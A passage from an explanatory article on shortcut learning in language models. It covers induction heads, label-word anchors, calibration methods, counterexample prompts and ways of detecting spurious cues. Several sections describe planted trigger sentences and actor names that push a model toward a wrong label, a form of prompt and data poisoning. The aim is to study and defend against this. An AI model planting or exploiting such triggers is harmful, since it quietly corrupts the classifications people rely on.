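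They also told the model which group each demonstration belonged to, as GroupDRO requires. In addition, they replaced a quarter of the queries with copies of earlier demonstrations, so that the model could answer by finding the original and repeating its label. The copies cut the slow first phase of training from about 10,000 steps to 3,000 and improved accuracy modestly. The table shows how the resulting model did on tasks it had not trained on. The first row gives accuracy on the examples with replaced numbers, and the other rows give worst-group accuracy.

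| Test | Demonstrations | Transformer | ERM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New iNaturalist categories | 400 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 99.0 |
| Waterbirds | 256 | 92.2 | 88.1 | 89.8 |
| Waterbirds-severe | 256 | 2.3 | 65.4 | 78.6 |

The model handled new categories and a real background, but it failed almost completely on the severe version. In tests with added vectors of different strengths, accuracy held up until the vector was about 40% as long as the average embedding.

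The most useful result for language models is that the same network used the cue or ignored it depending on whether the cue still predicted the answers during training. A similar pressure may act on language models. Patterns at the start of a document usually continue to the end, so a model learning to predict the next token does better by following them, even when they are accidental. But this is only an analogy, because the transformers in these experiments trained on two-way classification, almost always of pictures, with one known cue. A language model trains on varied text, in which the word "sentiment" appears many times before the model is given its first demonstration. The experiments can't show how strong the tendency is in GPT-3.5, or whether balanced queries would reduce it there.

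### Induction heads

A transformer processes text in layers, and each layer contains several *attention heads*. At each token, a head gives every earlier token *j* (and the token itself) a score *s*ⱼ, turns the scores into weights

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

and copies in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a kind of head that continues repeated sequences. If token A was followed by B earlier in the text and A now appears again, an *induction head* gives B a high weight and makes it more probable as the next token. This takes two heads in different layers. The first adds to each token a record of the token before it, so B carries the information that it came after A. The second, the induction head itself, looks for a token whose record matches the current one.

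The simplest version of this mechanism wouldn't produce a shortcut in the steak review. The prompt ends with "Sentiment:", which precedes all four demonstration labels, so the match finds two positive labels and two negative ones. To favour the positive labels, the match has to extend back to "This is a shortcut." The paper's definition allows this, since an induction head may match several recent tokens. Suppose the longer match gives each positive label a score of 2 and each negative label a score of 0. If we ignore all other tokens, the two positive labels together receive 2e²/(2e² + 2), or 88%, of the head's attention, and "positive" becomes more probable whatever the review is about.

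An induction head would thus be one way for a model to copy the label of a single demonstration that contains the trigger. It would also make a trigger more effective at the end of the text, as in Zhao and colleagues' results, because the trigger is then among the most recent tokens.

The evidence that induction heads matter is strongest for exact repetition. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off these heads while models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

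The evidence that induction heads explain how models learn a task from demonstrations is weaker. Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence for small models but mostly correlations for large ones, and they measured in-context learning mainly by how much easier later tokens in a text are to predict than earlier ones. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that when models were given demonstrations, removing induction heads lowered accuracy barely more than removing random heads. Removing *function vector heads*, which carry a compact representation of the task, lowered accuracy significantly.

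### What the label words store

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, studied ordinary classification prompts in GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They suggested that early layers gather information about each demonstration text at its label word, and that later layers retrieve it from there to make the prediction.

To test the first step, they blocked the label words from receiving information from the text before them. Blocking this in the first five layers changed the models' answers a lot. Blocking it in the last five layers, or for randomly chosen other words, changed them little. To test the second step, they checked whether the attention from the end of the prompt to a label word predicted the model's answer. The score for this prediction reached almost 0.8 in the later layers, where 0.5 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The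 blocking experiment is causal evidence, but the attention result is only a correlation, and neither test involved a misleading cue.

Gao and Gao have since traced these steps in more detail in three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In one of them, Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each demonstration's text into its label token. About ninety later heads compare these classes with that of the test text and copy the matching labels. Gao and Gao call these later heads induction heads keyed on a class. In one test, replacing one demonstration's text with a text of the other class, while keeping its label, shifted the odds between the two labels by a factor of about 18. Replacing it with a different text of the same class shifted them by only about 8%. The heads found in the base model still played the same roles after instruction training.

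A planted sentence could affect this process at the first step. If the two "positive" tokens carry information about "This is a shortcut.", later heads could use that information, instead of sentiment, to match the steak review to them. The experiment with replaced texts suggests that a text's wording normally has little influence beyond indicating its class. But none of those prompts contained a sentence paired with one label, so the experiment doesn't rule out this possibility.

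### Actor names in a fine-tuned model

The most direct study of a shortcut inside a language model looks at fine-tuning, so its results may not apply to prompts. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 25,000 film reviews, after inserting one actor's name into a few positive reviews and another's into a few negative ones. Although only 0.3% of the reviews contained these names, accuracy on positive test reviews fell from 84% to 54% when they included the name from the negative training reviews, and accuracy on negative test reviews fell from 70% to 33% when they included the name from the positive ones.

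To find the components responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on the same review with the actor's name and with a neutral name, then swapped the internal values of individual components between the two runs. Early layers turned the name into information about a label, and a few attention heads near the end of the network, especially one in the last layer, carried that information to the position where the model gives its answer. Switching these heads off cut the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than a point. Most of the remaining loss came from the "positive" actor.

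This model stores the link between name and label in its weights, like the clusters of concept words that Yuhang Zhou and colleagues found in DistilBERT, so the heads did not depend on a prompt to supply it. Similar heads might still carry a shortcut from a prompt to the answer, but testing this would need a separate experiment.

### Exact matches and shared subjects

Concepts such as food may have had much less effect than planted sentences partly because their wording varied. Induction heads would explain this, because they can match a repeated sentence token by token but can't match two different words for food. None of these studies tested this hypothesis.

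*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence. In four models with about 7 billion parameters, the researchers found two sets of heads for copying, one that copies token by token and one that copies whole words by meaning. Removing the token-copying heads from Llama 2 left it unable to repeat nonsense but still able to translate words. When they removed the word-copying heads instead, it got worse at translation and synonyms but could still repeat nonsense. When they removed 32 of the token-copying heads and asked the model to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence.

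So models have a separate mechanism for exact repetition, as the hypothesis requires, but they can also match by meaning. Feucht and colleagues call the heads that match by meaning "concept" heads, but by "concept" they mean single words and names, which are much narrower than a subject like food. Gao and Gao's results are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. In one of their tasks, the labels separated sentences about food from sentences about animals, and the models matched sentences of the same class even when they shared no wording. This mechanism could therefore support a food rule. That rule may have had little effect in the biased prompts because sentiment was easier to match.

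Removing the token-copying heads from one model and giving it both kinds of prompt would test the hypothesis. If it is right, the planted sentence should lose most of its effect, while accuracy on clean reviews and the small effect of food should stay about the same. A simpler test, which needs no access to the model's internals, would keep "This is a shortcut." in the demonstrations but end the steak review with "What you see here is a quick way through." If the model relies on exact matches, the reworded sentence should have little effect.

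## Calibration, counterexamples and detection

Removing attention heads requires access to a model's internals. Someone who uses a model through a company's interface can change the prompt and, at best, see the label probabilities. Calibration corrects those probabilities, but it was designed for *label bias*, a model's preference for some label words regardless of the test text, so it may not help against shortcuts.

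### Label bias and contextual calibration

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) identified three sources of label bias in GPT-3. The model favoured the label that occurred most often in the demonstrations, labels near the end of the prompt, and label words that are common in ordinary text. After three positive demonstrations followed by a negative one, the 2.7-billion-parameter version labelled nearly 90% of SST2 reviews negative, although only half were negative. On DBPedia, a dataset with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

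The order of the demonstrations can therefore matter as much as their content. Reordering four demonstrations could raise the smaller model's accuracy on SST2 from 54% to 93%. In the steak prompt, where the last demonstration is negative, a preference for the most recent label would partly hide the effect of the trigger.

Tony Zhao and colleagues found that these biases typically shift the probabilities for all test texts in the same direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 labelled many negative reviews positive, but it would have got 94% of the reviews right by answering "positive" only above a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.5. *Contextual calibration* estimates a better threshold without any labelled data. The user replaces the test text with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", and records the label probabilities. An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but after one positive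 and one negative demonstration, GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. If *x*₀ is the content-free input, the corrected prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \frac{p(y \mid P, x)}{p(y \mid P, x_0)}$$

Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 and "negative" 0.3 when the input is "N/A", and 0.6 and 0.4 when the input is a test review. Without calibration, the answer is "positive". Calibration divides the review's probabilities by those for "N/A", which gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for "positive" and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for "negative", so the answer changes to "negative". With two labels, this is the same as raising the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.7, the probability of "positive" for "N/A".

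The gains were largest where accuracy had been low. With four demonstrations from SST2, calibration raised accuracy from 59.1% to 79.9% for the smaller GPT-3 model, but only from 93.6% to 94.3% for the largest. The gains also depended on the content-free input. In a test with one demonstration, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.4% when that input was "the man." but only to 69.1% when it was "the". In their main experiments, the researchers averaged the results for "N/A", a mask token and an empty text.

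### Random words from the task

"N/A" doesn't resemble a review or a tweet, so calibrating with it can miss a bias that comes from the task's vocabulary. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found a large bias of this kind in hate speech detection. GPT-J favored neither "neutral" nor "hate" when given random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when the random words came from the dataset's tweets.

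Their variant, *domain-context calibration*, builds the content-free input from such words. It draws as many words from the unlabelled test texts as an average text contains, repeats this *M* = 20 times, and averages the label probabilities:

$$\bar{p}(y \mid P) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(y \mid P, \text{random text}_j)$$

It then divides by this average instead of the probabilities for "N/A". The table gives the average macro F1 with eight demonstrations on three tweet datasets, which the researchers chose because the tweets' vocabulary strongly favours one label.

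| Model | No calibration | Contextual | Domain-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 58.5 | 57.3 | 71.9 |

Fifty unlabelled texts were enough for a stable estimate. Fei and colleagues also replaced "neutral" and "hate" with "X" and "Y". This removed the bias from the vocabulary, but the original labels gave better results after domain-context calibration, presumably because they indicate the task.

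### Why calibration leaves a shortcut in place

Both methods apply the same correction to every test text, whereas a trigger affects only the texts that contain it. The odds of "positive" (its probability divided by that of "negative") make the problem easy to see. Calibration divides every text's odds by the same number *c*, the odds for the content-free input. Suppose a review has odds *o* without the trigger and *ko* with it. After calibration, the odds are *o*/*c* and *ko*/*c*, and

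$$\frac{ko/c}{o/c} = k$$

The trigger still multiplies the odds by *k*, whatever the value of *c*.

In the following invented example, the content-free input again gets 0.7 for "positive", so *c* = 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. The last two columns give the probability of "positive", rescaled after calibration so that the probabilities of the two labels add up to 1.

| Review | Correct label | Before | After |
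|---|---|---|---|
| Steak review, no trigger | negative | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Steak review with "This is a shortcut." | negative | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Mild praise for a hotel, no trigger | positive | 0.65 | 0.44 |

The trigger multiplies the steak review's odds of "positive" by 12 both before and after calibration. After calibration, the model still labels the steak review positive and now also mislabels the hotel review. No single threshold labels both correctly, because the model gives the steak complaint a higher probability of "positive" than the hotel praise. If the hotel review had scored 0.9, a threshold of 0.8 would have labeled both correctly, so a uniform correction can sometimes fix the labels even though it doesn't weaken the trigger.

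More flexible methods have the same limitation if they use only the label probabilities. *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022) replaces the division with clusters of the model's outputs, one for each label. With four demonstrations, this raised the average score of BLOOM, an open language model, from 71.7 to 78.5, compared with 75.9 for contextual calibration. But the method still gives the same answer to two reviews with the same label probabilities, even if a trigger caused those probabilities in one review and the content caused them in the other.

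An anti-shortcut test set that contains only negative reviews could make calibration look more effective than it is, because any correction that favours "negative" improves the score. A fair test would also include positive reviews without the trigger, like the one about the hotel.

A user who knew the trigger could calibrate separately for the texts that contain it, using "N/A. This is a shortcut." as the content-free input. This would estimate how much the trigger itself shifts predictions towards "positive". Deleting the trigger sentence from the prompt would be simpler, though.

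### When a model ignores the demonstrated labels

In *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024) studied what they call the *demonstration shortcut*, in which a model relies on what it already associates with the demonstration texts instead of learning from their labels. This is the opposite of following a planted trigger, where the model relies too much on a pattern in its demonstrations. The demonstration shortcut doesn't need a cue that predicts the labels, and Song and colleagues' survey lists it among the preferences that come from training.

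In their example, GPT-J had to assign an article about the video game *Grand Theft Auto* to world news, sports, business or technology. The correct label was technology. The model answered "business" with one set of demonstrations and "sports" with another. Both sets contained each label equally often and in the same order, but all the articles in the first related to business, and those in the second leaned towards sports. The researchers then tried four such sets on 100 test articles, 25 for each label. The label that matched the theme of the demonstrations always had the highest average probability, though with the technology set it led by only 0.28 to 0.27.

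Their remedy, *In-Context Calibration*, estimates this influence from the demonstrations themselves. It takes one demonstration out of the prompt, gives its text to the model as if it were a test text, and records the label probabilities *P*ᵢ. It then does the same with the words of that text in random order, which gives *P*<sub>R(i)</sub>. The shuffled version captures associations with single words, such as "Singapore" with world news, apart from the meaning of the whole text. After repeating this for all *K* demonstrations, the method averages the results and divides the test text's probabilities by the average:

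$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \frac{p(y \mid P, x)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(\lambda P_i + (1-\lambda) P_{R(i)}\right)}$$

The weight λ was 0.5 in the main experiments. With eight demonstrations, the method needs 16 extra model runs, but only once per prompt, because the denominator doesn't depend on the test text.

Here is GPT-J's average macro F1 on 27 datasets, with the ordinary labels and with numbers that the researchers assigned to the labels at random:

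| Method | Ordinary labels | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| In-Context Calibration | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Without the shuffled texts (λ = 1) | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| With only the shuffled texts (λ = 0) | 0.56 | 0.46 |

The improvement with random numbers is the better evidence that the model learned more from the demonstrations, because only the demonstrations showed what each number meant. The method also raised the score of a much larger model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, by 15% with ordinary labels and 9% with numbers.

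Jang and colleagues didn't plant cues in their prompts, and their method probably wouldn't help against planted cues. It too applies one correction to every test text, and in the steak prompt that correction might have no effect. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for each demonstration with the trigger and 0.1 for each one without. Both labels then average 0.5, so dividing by the averages changes nothing, and the model still labels the steak review positive.

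### How many counterexamples a prompt needs

Counterexamples address the shortcut more directly, because they change the evidence in the prompt. To break the food rule, the user includes both labels with food and both without, as in Yuhang Zhou and colleagues' balanced prompts, which makes four kinds of demonstration. With *k* yes-or-no cues and *L* labels, the number of kinds is

$$L \times 2^k$$

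Three cues, such as food, staff and a final exclamation mark, need 2 × 2³ = 16 kinds of demonstration. Ten cues need 2,048.

This adds computation to every query, because the model has to process all the demonstrations each time. If reviews average 100 words, sixteen of them add 1,600 words to the prompt. The user's data may also lack some kinds of review, such as complaints that mention the staff and end with an exclamation mark but say nothing about food. Someone then has to write them without introducing a new pattern.

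Four demonstrations can replace the full set if the aim is only to rule out rules based on the cues alone. However many cues there are, the prompt needs only a positive and a negative review that have all of them, and a positive and a negative review that have none. A rule based only on the cues must give both reviews in a pair the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. This prompt is much shorter, but none of its reviews mentions food without staff, so a review that mentions only food has no close match. If the model copies the label of the most similar demonstration, as Lyu and colleagues observed, its answer could depend on some other accidental resemblance.

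Either design requires the user to know the cues. A prompt that balances food across the labels can still link "positive" to the past tense. Choosing more demonstrations at random gives some protection against unknown cues. In the earlier calculation, about six of 100 features matched the labels by chance with four demonstrations. The average falls to 0.4 with eight demonstrations and almost to zero with sixteen. However, models can also follow a cue that matches most of the labels, as the experiments on text length showed. And if all of a firm's complaints come from its restaurants, a larger random sample will still link complaints to restaurants.

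Even a prompt that rules out the shortcut may not change the model's answers. In Si and colleagues' experiments, text-davinci-002 kept answering by sentiment even when counterexamples left punctuation as the only rule that fit all the demonstrations. The order of the demonstrations also matters, because a block of counterexamples labelled "negative" at the end could push the model towards answering "negative" for every text.

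### Other changes to the prompt

Instructions, meaningful label words and written reasoning can also steer a model, with the mixed results described in earlier sections. Song and colleagues list several other methods from research up to 2024. One, for multiple-choice questions, presents the options in several orders and takes a majority vote among the answers. This should work well against a preference for option (A), because a model that always picks the first option would choose different content each time, and the disagreement among its votes would reveal the problem. But reordering the options does not remove a cue in the wording of a question.

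Another method replaces names with placeholders, such as "Person A" for Bill Gates and "Company B" for Microsoft, so the model can't use what it has already learned about Gates. The user needs to know what type of word causes the error, but not which particular names.

A method called SenSel withholds answers that change when the prompt is slightly edited, because such answers are less likely to be correct. It might miss the steak review with the trigger "This is a shortcut.", because the model may answer "positive" every time if the edits leave that sentence in place.

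### Masking words to find a trigger

Song and colleagues point out that most research on shortcuts in prompts assumes the shortcut is known. Tang and colleagues offered no remedy for the triggers they planted, but they did suggest a way to find them. They adapted LIME, which explains a model's prediction by hiding parts of the input. They masked words in the demonstrations and measured how the model's performance changed. In prompts with two demonstrations, the trigger word "water" stood out. On SST2, they compared the trigger's average score with those of the two highest-scoring other words and concluded that the models put significant emphasis on the trigger.

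This is promising, but the trigger stood out on anti-shortcut reviews, which an experimenter can make only after choosing the trigger. In the researchers' controls, triggered demonstrations had hardly changed accuracy on clean reviews, so masking the trigger would probably reveal little on those. A user who doesn't know the trigger would have to rely on some of the test texts containing it by chance.

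A high score also doesn't mean that a word is a spurious cue. Masking "delicious" could change the answers a lot because the word helps show what the task is. Other cues could be missed because they occur more than once. A single triggered demonstration was enough to mislead the models, so masking one copy of a repeated sentence might have little effect. A topic such as food would be even harder to detect as a cue, since masking "noodles" still leaves "cake" in the prompt.

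### Proposing patterns and editing them out

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for cues in fine-tuned classifiers. Their procedure separates a pattern that exists in the data from one that the model uses:

1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as whether the second sentence contains "no", "not" or "never".
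2. A second language model checks the code, and the program merges patterns that largely duplicate each other.
3. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a label in one part of the training data and again in a separate part.
4. A screening test looks at texts that have the pattern but not its usual label, and checks whether the classifier gives them that label unusually often.
5. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the label still fits.

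For an original text *x* and its edited version *x*′, the measure of reliance is the change in the probability of the associated label *y*:

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x)$$

A pattern counts as used if the average change is below −3 percentage points and statistically significant.

On MNLI, the inference dataset, the first step produced 625 candidates, and ten of them reached the test with edited texts. BERT used nine of the ten, and RoBERTa, a related model with better pretraining, used six. The table shows five of the ten.

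| Pattern | Associated label | Average change (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | entailment | −15.0 | both |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | neutral | −11.1 | both |
| The second sentence contains a negation word | contradiction | −7.9 | both |
| The sentences contain opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | contradiction | −10.1 | BERT only |
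| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradiction | −7.4 | neither |

(The changes seem to be BERT's, since RoBERTa's was under 3 points for the pattern that only BERT used.)

Of the ten patterns, the one in the last row had the strongest statistical link with its label. Ravuru and Srivastava take its failure as a sign that models don't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. That is true in general, but this pattern is a weak example because the test may have had too few texts to confirm it. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, and its average effect was close to that of negation words.

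The edits seem fairly reliable, since 94 of the 100 that the researchers checked kept the correct label. But when a text contained several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so the change measured for any one pattern may include the effects of the others.

Once researchers knew the patterns, they could correct for them. The best of several training methods raised BERT's accuracy on McCoy and colleagues' misleading sentence pairs from about 52% to 65%. In a dataset of online comments, the procedure showed that toxicity classifiers relied on words for religious and ethnic groups. Retraining BERT's last layer on groups balanced for such patterns raised its worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that earlier researchers reached with hand-labelled groups.

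On film reviews, the procedure proposed words like "worst" and "excellent", and BERT did not depend on any of the 13 patterns that were common enough to test. This doesn't mean that BERT had no shortcuts on these reviews, because the edits had to preserve the sentiment. They removed particular words of praise but kept the review positive. A pattern also has to be simple enough to write as code, and the researchers acknowledge that the method can't detect topic and style. A list of dishes could approximate the food rule, but it would miss any dish that isn't on it.

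Ravuru and Srivastava tested only fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, not prompts. They also ran the discovery steps on data about which chatbot answers people prefer, but didn't test a model there. The statistical step would be of little use in a prompt, because among 100 features that each occur in four of eight demonstrations, one or two would, on average, match the labels perfectly by chance.

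The editing step could be more useful. An experimenter could ask a language model what distinguishes the positive demonstrations from the negative ones, then test each proposed feature with paired texts and a balanced prompt for comparison, as suggested for the shoe reviews.
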